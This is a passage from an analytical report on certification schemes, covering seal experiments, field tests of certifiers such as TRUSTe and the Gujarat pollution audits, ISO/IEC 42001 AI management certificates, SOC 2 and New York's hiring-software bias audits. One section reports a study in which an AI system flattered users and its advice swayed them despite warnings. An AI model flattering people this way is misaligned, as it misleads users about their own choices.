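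The clearest sign that laypeople can tell degrees of checking apart comes from scientific publishing. A preprint is a paper posted before other scientists have reviewed it. *Caution, Preprint!* (Wingen et al., 2022) found that a short explanation was enough for nonscientists to distinguish preprints from reviewed articles. Whether a paper has been reviewed is easier to grasp than how a process audit differs from a formal proof, which may be why participants could tell the levels of checking apart here but not with FinBot.

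None of the AI experiments asked participants how strong they thought the certifier's check was. An FDA experiment on health claims for foods and supplements offers a model for measuring this. The researchers used claims with intended levels of evidence from A, the strongest, to D, the weakest. Participants rated the evidence behind each claim under three labelling schemes, one of which printed grades, and the researchers compared these ratings with ratings of the same claims without a disclaimer.

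A similar test for AI could reuse the Bayes example from the theory of certification. Half the participants would read that the certifier passes 10% of unsafe systems, and the other half that it passes 80%. If both groups gave the same estimate of how likely a certified system is to be safe, the researchers would have directly measured the gap between what the certificate justifies and what readers believe, and could then test better wording.

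### From ratings to behaviour

Almost everyone in these experiments judged an invented product with nothing at stake, and most saw the mark once, for a few minutes. The trust people report may also be a poor guide to what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma over eight turns with an AI system that tended to flatter them. They saw either no label, a notice that they were talking to an AI, a warning that the AI was sycophantic, or that warning with a description of the possible effects on them. Both sycophancy warnings lowered trust slightly, by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, while the notice that it was an AI made no detectable difference. The warnings had only a limited effect on how far the AI's advice swayed people.

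A certificate with better wording might fail in the same way, making buyers more sceptical in a questionnaire without changing how they use the product. Flattery differs, though, because it works on people during the conversation, while a buyer usually has time to think about a certificate before signing a contract.

Using a system also changes what people think of it. *Certified But Imperfect*, the consulting firm OwnYourAI's summary of an academic experiment, describes 644 people who used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, those with a certified system trusted it more (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. Afterwards, trust depended mainly on how well the system had performed. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified, which lowered their trust. Certification also made people more likely to follow an unreliable system's correct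 advice, which is useful only if they still rejected its wrong advice. The firm sells AI services and is reporting second-hand, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

The FinBot experiment also supports this. After the investment decision, Tausch and colleagues told half the participants that their money had grown by 10% a year and the other half that it had shrunk by 3% a year. Those told of a gain rated their adviser's dependability at 4.9 out of 7, and those told of a loss rated it at 3.4. This difference was far larger than any seal produced, even though the researchers had named market conditions as one of the causes. People judged the adviser by an outcome that was partly luck. An AI system that rarely fails will give most of its users good outcomes, so their experience would strengthen trust in an undeserved certificate for a long time before a failure exposed it.

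Professional buyers might do better, because they can ask for the full report and have more to lose. The AI experiments recruited members of the public, and Tausch and colleagues propose repeating theirs with people who buy such systems for banks. The survey of doctors is a reason not to assume that these buyers would do better.

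## Field tests of certifiers outside AI

The experiments on seals measured what people believe about a mark. Testing whether the mark deserves that belief requires a measure of quality that does not come from the certifier. Such measures are rare, but researchers have found them for forensic dentists, websites and factories. Officials discovered the truth about a French brand of breast implant more than ten years after the certifier's first visit.

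### Bite marks

Forensic odontologists are dentists who, among other work, compare marks on a victim's skin with a suspect's teeth and testify in court about the comparison. In the United States, the American Board of Forensic Odontology certifies them. The American Bar Association's *Once Bitten, Courts Aren't Shy About Using Bitemark Testimony* quotes a 2009 report by the National Academies of Sciences, which found that nobody had scientifically established that teeth can leave a unique pattern in skin or that skin preserves it. The board now has a decision tree, a chart of questions that examiners answer in order.

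Freeman and Pretty (2015), in *Construct Validity of Bitemark Assessments Using the ABFO Bitemark Decision Tree*, tested the first steps of this chart, reasoning that if those were unreliable, the rest was worthless. They invited 103 certified examiners to judge photographs of the same 100 injuries, some of them suspected bites, and 39 finished. The examiners, who knew nothing about the cases, decided whether each injury was a human bite, suggestive of one, or neither, and whether they could make out dental arches and individual teeth in the bites. Nobody had an authoritative answer for each injury, so Freeman and Pretty measured how often the examiners agreed with one another.

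A press account of the results appears in CSIDDS's *A bitemark group discredits itself in public* (2015). The examiners first judged whether the photographs held enough evidence to tell if the injury was a human bite. They were unanimous in four of the 100 cases, and at least 90% of them agreed in 20. After three questions, at least 90% still agreed in only eight.

Unanimity among 39 people is a strict standard. If every examiner independently answered a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, all 39 would agree in only about 14 of 100 cases. At least 90% of them would agree in about 87 cases, but the real examiners reached that level of agreement in 20.

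Disagreement among examiners limits how accurate they can be as a group. If 20 examiners say an injury is a bite and 19 say it is not, at least 19 are wrong. Agreement would not have proved that the examiners were accurate, because 39 people who had learned the same mistaken rule would also agree. In a real case the examiner may see the victim and know what happened, which could help but could also reveal which answer the police expect.

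*Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, 2022) reviewed the field's foundations for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to a summary by CSAFE (2022), a forensic statistics centre, the review concluded that the data do not support any of the field's three premises: that a person's front teeth form a unique pattern, that the pattern transfers reliably to skin, and that examiners can analyse it accurately enough to include or exclude a suspect. NIST finalised the review a year later with minor changes.

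The board was therefore certifying dentists' training in a method that nobody had validated. A dentist could meet every requirement honestly and still have no reliable way to tell whose teeth had made a mark, or whether teeth had made it at all. Chiropractors' licences had the same limit, since they covered the practitioner and not the treatment.

The odontologists' reply, AAFS's *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*, objects that critics judge today's examiners by the standards of an earlier era. It also asks how many bite-mark opinions saliva tests and DNA later confirmed. That is a good question, because DNA could supply the independent answer that Freeman and Pretty lacked, but the odontologists say it is unanswered. They add that an outside body accredits the board after rigorously evaluating its guidelines. Accreditation can confirm that a certifier has rules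 and follows them, but it cannot make two examiners interpret a photograph the same way.

American courts have continued to admit bite-mark evidence, although a panel of presidential science advisers concluded in 2016 that the method was far from scientifically valid. The American Bar Association quotes the 2009 report's concession that the method can probably rule out a suspect reliably in some cases.

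### Privacy seals on websites

In the 2000s the best-known American privacy seal, which eBay showed on its registration page, came from TRUSTe, a company that certified how websites handled personal data. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software gave each web form a new email address and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers, and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

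Of about half a million popular sites, 924 had TRUSTe's seal. Fifty of those (5.4%) failed these tests, compared with 2.5% of the rest. One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, offered "free" gifts, and a tester who gave it an email address received 485 emails a week. The seal appeared on about 0.17% of trustworthy sites and about 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. By the rule in the Bayes example, visitors who saw the seal should have lowered their estimate of the odds that a site was trustworthy from about 39 to 1 to about 17 to 1.

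Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which an offer mostly attracts the people the seller least wants. Bad drivers, for example, have the most reason to buy generous car insurance. A seal is probably worth most to a site that visitors would otherwise distrust, such as one that plans to sell their email addresses, and less to a shop that everyone already knows. A certifier that examined applicants closely would reject the bad site. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments, so the sites that most wanted the seal could buy it for at most $7,999 a year.

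Sites should stop paying for such a seal once visitors learn to ignore it, but Edelman suggests that some visitors learn slowly, so later members benefit from the credibility of respectable early ones. None of the 28 members in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 1.8% of members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman had to judge every year's members by their behavior at the time of the study, so these figures miss early members that had misbehaved but since reformed or disappeared.

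TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Turning away those applicants makes the seal informative only if they were worse than those it certified. A site can also improve its privacy policy and still be worse than the average site.

TRUSTe could have made the better objection that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe's rules did not cover. A site could send its members hundreds of emails a week and keep the seal. Edelman answers that visitors take the seal as a general sign of good conduct, so conduct is the right thing to measure. The seal's failure is therefore one of validity as well as selection. Certified sites also tend to be more complex, which gives them more ways to fail a test. When Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads, TRUSTe's members still did worse,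 though by less.

TRUSTe rarely penalized members that broke its rules. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. It revoked two certificates in ten years.

BBBOnLine, a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, did better: only three of its 287 members on the list failed, or 1%. Its members also paid for their seals, but it evaluated applicants in detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. The evidence that this screening worked is thin. If its members had been no better than average, there would still have been about a 7% chance of three or fewer failures, and the advantage disappeared when Edelman looked only at sites with forms or downloads. Careful checking was also slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals when it closed the programme to new applicants.

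### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat's environmental audits had a better test than the privacy seals, because anyone with the right equipment can measure what comes out of a chimney. From 1996 the state required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. At most of these factories, a private auditor measured pollutants in air and waste water three times a year and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The safeguards looked strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report.

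But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative, which they report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system for two years.

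1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

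Near the end, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of factories still under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had also reported 73% of the factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, when only 19% were in that range. Honest mistakes would have fallen on both sides of the limit. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the readings in the old-style audits falsely showed compliance.

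The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at factories it was randomly assigned to than at factories that had hired it. The old system therefore led even capable auditors to file false reports. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors placed 39% of factories just below the particle limit, although 14% belonged there.

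The factories also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in waste water, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system influenced the result, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

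The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. Factories that exceeded a limit by less than half faced a closure notice or loss of electricity in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for those at more than ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore put the dirtiest factories at the greatest risk of these penalties, and those factories were the ones that cut their pollution.

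Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they could not separate the effects. They argue that the parts support one another. An auditor could take a higher fee without doing more work if nobody re-checked the readings, and re-checks alone would still give auditors a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But it was probably not enough by itself, because taking real samples cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than making up the numbers, and the best-paid auditors earned only 17,500 more than the worst-paid. An auditor who thought only of that year's income would still have gained by cheating, so the fear of losing future work probably mattered as well.

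The reformed audits are a certification scheme that has been shown to work, and they seem to be worth the money. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 and a benefit of $7,300 per factory, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The trial also lasted only two years, which is too short to show whether the colleges would eventually start colluding with the auditors.

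J-PAL reports that in 2015 Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that also require random assignment and allow the ministry to bar auditors who falsify data. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, although fees were central to the package that worked. Another clause mentions audits assigned by project owners, which could restore the old arrangement. On 30 December 2025 the ministry was still choosing the agency that would run the scheme.

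Another weakness is that the findings of Indian environmental audits have rarely reached the public in more than three decades, according to Nivit Kumar Yadav of the Centre for Science and Environment, a research group in New Delhi, in Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* (2025).

### Breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. To sell them in the European Union, it needed the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements. Manufacturers of high-risk medical devices had to involve a notified body, an inspection organisation designated by a government, and could choose which one. PIP chose the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland.

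TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). The certifier never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2010 French officials established that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed in 2012 and sued TÜV Rheinland.

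EU law at the time required the certifier to examine the design file, audit the manufacturer's quality system (its documented procedures for making the product), inspect the premises and return periodically. It also allowed the certifier to visit unannounced, test products and demand any information it needed, but the Court held that the certifier had no general duty to do any of these three things. The certifier had to act with due diligence, and if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps.

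A certifier could therefore follow the rules for ten years without learning what was inside the implants. The audit examined the procedures PIP said it followed, and because visits were announced, PIP could arrange to follow them just for the day. The certifier also had a duty to investigate only if it had evidence of a problem, which it was unlikely to find without investigating.

PIP's records would probably have been enough to show that it was using unapproved gel in its breast implants. In February 2021 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence held that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed that PIP was buying far too little gel from its only authorised supplier for the number of implants it made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). For example, if a factory buys 3 tonnes of approved gel a year and makes 50,000 implants with 300 grams of gel in each, the implants contain 15 tonnes,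 so 12 tonnes must have come from somewhere else. Doctors had also noticed that the implants were rupturing at an abnormally high rate, as DW's *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021) reports.

A German appeal court rejected Schmitt's claim against the certifier. In its view, the certifier's work was not meant to protect patients, and regular announced visits were enough when nobody suspected fraud. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the work was meant to protect patients, but left the conditions for liability to national law.

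In France the outcome changed several times. A court first ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay damages, but an appeal court then told some 1,700 women to return the money. France's highest court overturned that ruling (Medical Xpress, *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants*, 2018). In 2021 an appeal court in Aix awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, a total of about €40 million, and in May of that year another appeal court found the certifier negligent towards 2,700 more. TÜV Rheinland maintained that others were to blame. In 2024 France's highest court held that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

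### Why the schemes differed

| Scheme | Did the check measure what people cared about? | Who paid | How failures came to light | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bite-mark examiners | No, the method lacked validation | Examiners paid the board | Through DNA evidence, if at all | None for using the method |
| TRUSTe seal | Partly, with more attention to policies than to conduct | The website | Outside complaints and lawsuits | Two revocations in ten years |
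| Gujarat audits, old system | Yes | The factory, which chose the auditor | Rarely, because nobody routinely re-checked | Loss of certification, on paper |
| Gujarat audits, new system | Yes | A central fund | Random re-checks | Lower pay, and perhaps lost work |
| PIP implants | No, the audits covered procedures and not the gel | The manufacturer | French officials found the wrong silicone in 2010 | Damages after years of lawsuits |

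The other reforms can only help as far as the test itself is valid. Assigning bite-mark examiners at random could free them from pressure to please the lawyers who hire them, but Freeman and Pretty's examiners faced no such pressure and still disagreed. Gujarat's reform succeeded because the state already had a sound way to measure pollution, and auditors only needed a reason to use it. Counting how often a chatbot recommends an overdose is similar to taking a chimney reading, while an expert's opinion that an AI system is "trustworthy" is more like a bite-mark judgement.

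Client payment does not always make a certification scheme bad. TRUSTe and BBBOnLine both relied on fees from the sites they certified, yet BBBOnLine seems to have been more careful. Client payment does the most damage when clients can also choose a lenient certifier and nobody checks the results, as in Gujarat before the reform.

Re-checks catch invented results quickly even when they cover few cases. If one in five factories is re-checked at random, an auditor who invents the readings for ten factories has about an 11% chance that none of them is re-checked. Strausz's model, in which reputation keeps certifiers honest, assumes that buyers always discover a false report. But patients could not see what was in their implants, and a jury cannot tell whether a bite-mark opinion is right, so reputation was a weak safeguard in both cases.

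Gujarat threatened dishonest auditors with decertification from the start, but the threat had little effect while nobody re-measured the pollution. The French damages were large, but courts ordered them only after officials had exposed PIP's fraud, too late to change how TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP. The damages may still make other certifiers more careful. Certified firms also have to face the threat of a penalty, since honest audits reduced pollution only at factories that had reason to fear the regulator.

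## What AI management certificates examine

TÜV Rheinland audited how PIP said it made its implants, but never tested the gel inside them. The best-known AI certificate has a similar limit, because it covers how an organisation manages AI, not how any model behaves. It is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that ISO (2023) and IEC wrote for organisations of any size that provide or use AI. The think tank CEPA reports that AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold the certificate, and calls it AI's first global trust mark.

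### What the standard asks for

The requirements fill about twelve pages, in clauses 4 to 10, and follow the same outline as ISO's standards for quality and information security. Suppose the company that sells the medicines chatbot applies the requirements.

- Clause 4 (context): the company works out what its AI is for, who has a stake in it and which of those people's requirements it will address. It then sets the scope, meaning the products, teams and offices that the system will cover.
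- Clause 5 (leadership): senior managers approve a written AI policy and decide who is responsible for what, as Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements* explains.
- Clause 6 (planning): the company decides how much risk it will accept, lists its risks, assesses how the chatbot could affect people and chooses controls. A control is any measure that changes a risk, such as having a pharmacist review a sample of answers.
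- Clause 7 (support): it provides money, competent staff and proper records.
- Clause 8 (operation): it carries out these plans, and repeats the assessments when something important changes.
- Clause 9 (evaluation): it monitors the results, audits itself, and has senior managers review what it finds.
- Clause 10 (improvement): when it breaks one of its own rules, it corrects the cause and not only the instance.

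The standard lists controls, but the company may omit some if it justifies the omission in a statement of applicability. According to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page, the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Under the standard, a control also "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect", so a pharmacist's review of answers counts as a control even if the pharmacist misses most of the errors.

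The standard sets no maximum for how often the chatbot may recommend an overdose. One company might tolerate unsafe answers to 2% of dosing questions and another 10%, and both could pass if they had recorded their limits, given reasons for them, measured the results and acted on them. An auditor could still object to an absurd limit, because the company must also consider the law and the people its product affects.

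The clauses push a company towards testing, since one that had never measured its chatbot's answers would have trouble showing that it monitors anything. But the company chooses the tests and decides what counts as a good result. IBM, which holds the certificate, describes stress-testing its Granite models against real-world threats as going "beyond certification requirements".

### From application to expiry

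Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes an audit in two stages and a certificate that lasts three years. For the chatbot company, it would go roughly like this:

1. The company proposes a scope. It might include the chatbot but leave out a newer product that helps doctors write prescriptions.
2. In the first stage, auditors read the policy, the risk assessments and the rest of the paperwork, and check whether the system is complete on paper.
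3. In the second stage, they check whether staff follow it, by interviewing people and examining records. They may do some of this remotely.
4. The certifier decides whether the company conforms, and issues a certificate that states the scope and the expiry date.
5. Auditors return each year for a surveillance audit. If they find serious problems, the certifier can suspend the certificate, withdraw it or narrow its scope.
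6. After three years the certificate expires, unless the company passes a recertification audit.

EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2026), issued to Google for the quality management standard ISO 9001, covers, for example, only the processes by which Google develops, deploys and supports software for enterprise customers in two product areas. It expires in June 2027. It states that, because such assessments rely on samples, it does not express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization". It also does not authorise Google to label products or services.

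Auditors check only a sample of records, so they can miss a lot. Suppose the chatbot company updated its model 40 times in a year and skipped its own compulsory impact assessment for four of them. An auditor who picks five updates at random has a 57% chance of seeing only complete records. Surveillance audits in later years could catch the company if it keeps skipping assessments, but by then the four updates will have long been in use.

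### Who approves the certifiers

ISO writes standards, but private certifiers inspect companies and issue certificates, and accreditation bodies approve the certifiers. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredited Schellman, which certified Anthropic and AWS, and the International Accreditation Service accredited Mastermind, which certified several Microsoft products. CEPA reports that Britain's national accreditation body, the UK Accreditation Service, accredited its first certifier for this standard, the British Standards Institution (BSI), in January 2026.

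Accreditation also gives a certificate recognition abroad. According to AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* page, every country with a member in the International Accreditation Forum recognises Schellman's certificates. This spares companies a separate audit in each country, but one lenient accreditation body could then weaken the certificate everywhere.

For years, all these bodies have worked from ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general rulebook for certifying management systems of any kind. ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI. It is for certifiers and the accreditation bodies that assess them (ISO, 2025), and covers conflicts of interest, what auditors must know about AI, remote audits, surveillance and the wording of the certificate.

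Nearly half of its 31 pages deal with how long an audit should take, including worked examples. Audits too cheap to be done properly were part of what went wrong in Gujarat, and a minimum audit time makes it harder for a certifier to win clients by doing less work. But AI companies still choose and pay their certifiers, which was the other part of the Gujarat problem.

ISO published these rules in July 2025, after AWS, Google Cloud, Anthropic and Microsoft 365 Copilot had received their first certificates. The accreditation bodies may have asked for AI expertise before then, perhaps by using a draft. But BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) says it sets specific competence criteria because the market is new, which suggests that the general rules were not enough.

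### What developers say about their certificates

An accurate announcement would say that an outside auditor examined how the company manages AI in certain named services. AWS comes closest. It says on its page that the certificate covers its "AI management process over a specified scope of services", and that customers do not become certified by using those services. In its 2024 announcement, AWS named four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe.

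Other companies extend the claim from the management system to the product. Manfra (2024), who runs risk and compliance at Google Cloud, wrote in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* that the certificate let customers be surer that Google's services "meet the industry standards for quality, safety, and ethical considerations". This is an overstatement, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no safety level for a service to meet. Google in effect concedes this on its compliance page, where it says that the standard mandates no specific controls.

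Microsoft announced that its Azure AI Foundry Models, which include OpenAI's models, and its Security Copilot "are validated by an independent third party". The next sentence is more careful, mentioning governance and risk management, but a customer could easily conclude that somebody had tested the models. Another Microsoft post goes further by connecting the certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot with a product that is "rigorously tested and independently validated". Microsoft may well have tested Copilot rigorously itself, but the certificate does not show that an outsider did.

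Anthropic (2025) is more careful in its main claim, that the certificate independently validates its framework for identifying and reducing risks. It lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" as part of that framework. An auditor can confirm that Anthropic has such a process without knowing whether its models behave as intended, a distinction the announcement does not explain. Anthropic also hopes to assure the public of its "strong commitment to AI safety". A management certificate is some evidence of commitment, but readers may take it as evidence of safety.

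A company's claim can also be hard to check against the scope of its certificate. OpenAI makes the broadest claim of these companies, stating on its *Security & privacy* page that its AI management system covers its consumer and business products and its models. Customers cannot check this for a particular product in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), which shows which enterprise products its security and privacy audits cover but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic lists its certificate on a help page about commercial products and directs users of its consumer products to a different page. Its entry in a public register, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), describes the purpose of the standard but gives no scope.

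The companies' wording makes this worse. OpenAI lists its certificates under the heading "Our accreditations", and Salesforce says it achieved "accreditation", although accreditation is for certifiers. OpenAI also says on its page that a cloud security register "evaluated" some of its products, but the register's badge, shown in the same row as the ISO certificates, is labelled "Self-Assessment".

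Press coverage can exaggerate claims further. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* accurately reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit examined the management system, including governance, data management and human oversight. The headline of Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes AI Security Audit Again With Zero Issues* presents the audit as a security audit of the product.

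The "zero issues" in that headline refers to two consecutive audits that found no failures to conform. AWS also reported no findings at its first surveillance audit, in November 2025. These are good results, but how good depends on how often certifiers find nothing wrong in general. If 90% of surveillance audits end that way, we learn very little from a clean one.

Certifiers have their own reasons to make the certificate sound impressive. A brochure from BSI (2025) tells prospective clients that certification signals adherence to "the highest standards of ethical and responsible AI use". BSI sells the audits and an optional assessment of whether a client is ready for one. The assessment can save a client from an expensive failure, but a certifier that has told a client it is ready may find it awkward to refuse the certificate.

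Most of these companies' statements are defensible if read carefully by someone who knows the standard, and none is as false as Peanut Corporation's test results. The experiments on AI seals suggest that few people read such statements that way. Swiss participants, for example, trusted a diagnostic AI more after learning about a label that did not cover whether its diagnoses were right.

### SOC 2 reports and AIUC-1

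Corporate buyers often also ask for a SOC 2 report, which is an audit report, not a certificate. An accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and gives an opinion. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Unlike an ISO certificate, which is usually a page or two long, a Type 2 report describes the auditor's tests and lists any that a control failed.

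The five groups of criteria are security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* says that the company's latest Type 2 report covers the first four, for the year to 30 June 2026. Processing integrity, the missing group, covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately. It comes closest to testing whether an answer is right, though accountants wrote it with things like payment processing in mind and it would fit a chatbot awkwardly. A hospital can therefore learn from OpenAI's report whether controls protected patients' data, but not whether the model gives good advice about medicines.

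OpenAI states on its security page only that it "has undergone" a SOC 2 examination. Customers can log in to the portal and read the auditor's conclusions, but the public sees only the badge.

AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents from the company AIUC, comes closer to examining what an AI system does. Agents are systems that take actions such as issuing refunds or changing files. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reports that the AICPA and AIUC now offer the certificate together with a SOC 2 examination, and that it adds quarterly technical tests of the agent itself.

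The quarterly retest is an improvement for products that change often. If an update introduces a dangerous fault at a random time, the next quarterly test is on average about six weeks away, while the next annual visit is about six months away. Either might still miss the fault. Whether AIUC-1's tests catch it depends on whether they resemble what the agent will do for the customer. For example, testers who check only whether an agent leaks passwords will not find out that it issues refunds to the wrong people.

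If the two are sold together, buyers may also credit the accountants with the technical tests, or assume that the tests covered everything in the SOC 2 report. Desai sees a similar risk in AI companies' promise to the White House to hire outside auditors. If an assessment leaves out major risks, Desai warns, "customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement of the system". Desai's firm sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the warning also applies to the firm's own certificates.

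### Audits on paper only

An auditor could also skip the work, copy a standard text into each client's report, change the name and sign it. Compliance audits are vulnerable to this for the same reasons Gujarat's old pollution audits were, and their evidence is mostly documents, which are easier to invent than a chimney reading.

Buyers have some protection against forgery because they can look up a certificate number in Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory*. Google Cloud points its customers to a similar database from the International Accreditation Forum. A listing shows that a certifier issued the certificate, but not that anyone examined the records behind it. SOC 2 has no comparable public list because companies usually share the reports privately, so a buyer has to read the report and judge whether its tests are specific to the company. It would be a bad sign if reports for two suppliers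 described the same tests in the same words, but few buyers are in a position to notice.

Accreditation bodies can do more, because they can inspect a certifier's files and watch its auditors at work. But neither system has anything like Gujarat's random re-checks. For a management certificate, a second auditor could draw a fresh sample of records from a few certified companies and compare the findings.

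### What a buyer can reasonably conclude

A hospital that buys from a certified company can reasonably believe that, within the certificate's stated scope, someone is responsible for AI risks, the company has written those risks down, and an outsider has looked at how it handles them. CEPA is right that this is valuable to nervous corporate customers. Most of them could never send their own auditors to Microsoft or Anthropic, and one audit that thousands of customers can rely on is much cheaper than thousands of questionnaires.

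The certificate matters most when something goes wrong. If the chatbot gives a patient a dangerous answer, a company with a working management system has a person to call, a record of which version gave the answer, and a procedure for finding the cause. A cheaper rival may have none of these, even if its chatbot makes no more mistakes.

A management certificate also stays relevant longer than a test result, which applies only to the version tested. A management system should require the company to assess each new model before releasing it, so the certificate still has some value after an update. But the certificate is less precise, because the hospital cannot learn from it how often any version recommends an overdose.

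Some of the demand for certificates has little to do with safety. A purchasing department may ask for one because its own rules require it, or because it wants to show later that it took care. This resembles the ceremony Meyer and Rowan described, but it does no harm if the hospital also asks for evidence about doses. European buyers may have another reason to look elsewhere, because a separate European standard, not ISO/IEC 42001, is meant to help companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

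## Required bias audits of hiring software in New York City

A company can hold an AI management certificate even if no outsider has measured what its software does. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires such a measurement for some hiring software. An employer in the city may use this software to help choose whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants at least ten business days ahead that software will assess them. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes New York as the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

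The law concerns software that produces a score, ranking or recommendation, such as a program that sorts résumés. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, limits it to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override a human's judgement. An employer may therefore need an audit for a program that another employer can use without one.

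### The impact ratio

The main result of each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 divided by 0.50, or 0.8, and the men's is 1. For software that scores applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

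Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 does not adopt this rule or set any other pass mark. The city's rules include an invented example of software that scores applicants for "culture fit". Three of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, so the women's ratio is 0.33. An employer could post that figure and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144, though it might face a lawsuit under other discrimination laws.

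Ratios for small groups can also change a lot by chance. In another of the city's examples, the software selects seven of 17 Native American women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids such swings, but audits can then leave out results for the smallest groups. Wright and colleagues found that audits omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

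### How a coin toss would do

Suppose the employer in the 200-applicant example replaces its software with a coin toss. On average, 50 men and 50 women advance, and the impact ratio is close to 1. With so few applicants, it would fall below 0.8 by chance about one time in ten, but with 2,000 applicants that would almost never happen. The impact ratio only compares groups with each other, so it doesn't measure whether the people who advance can do the job.

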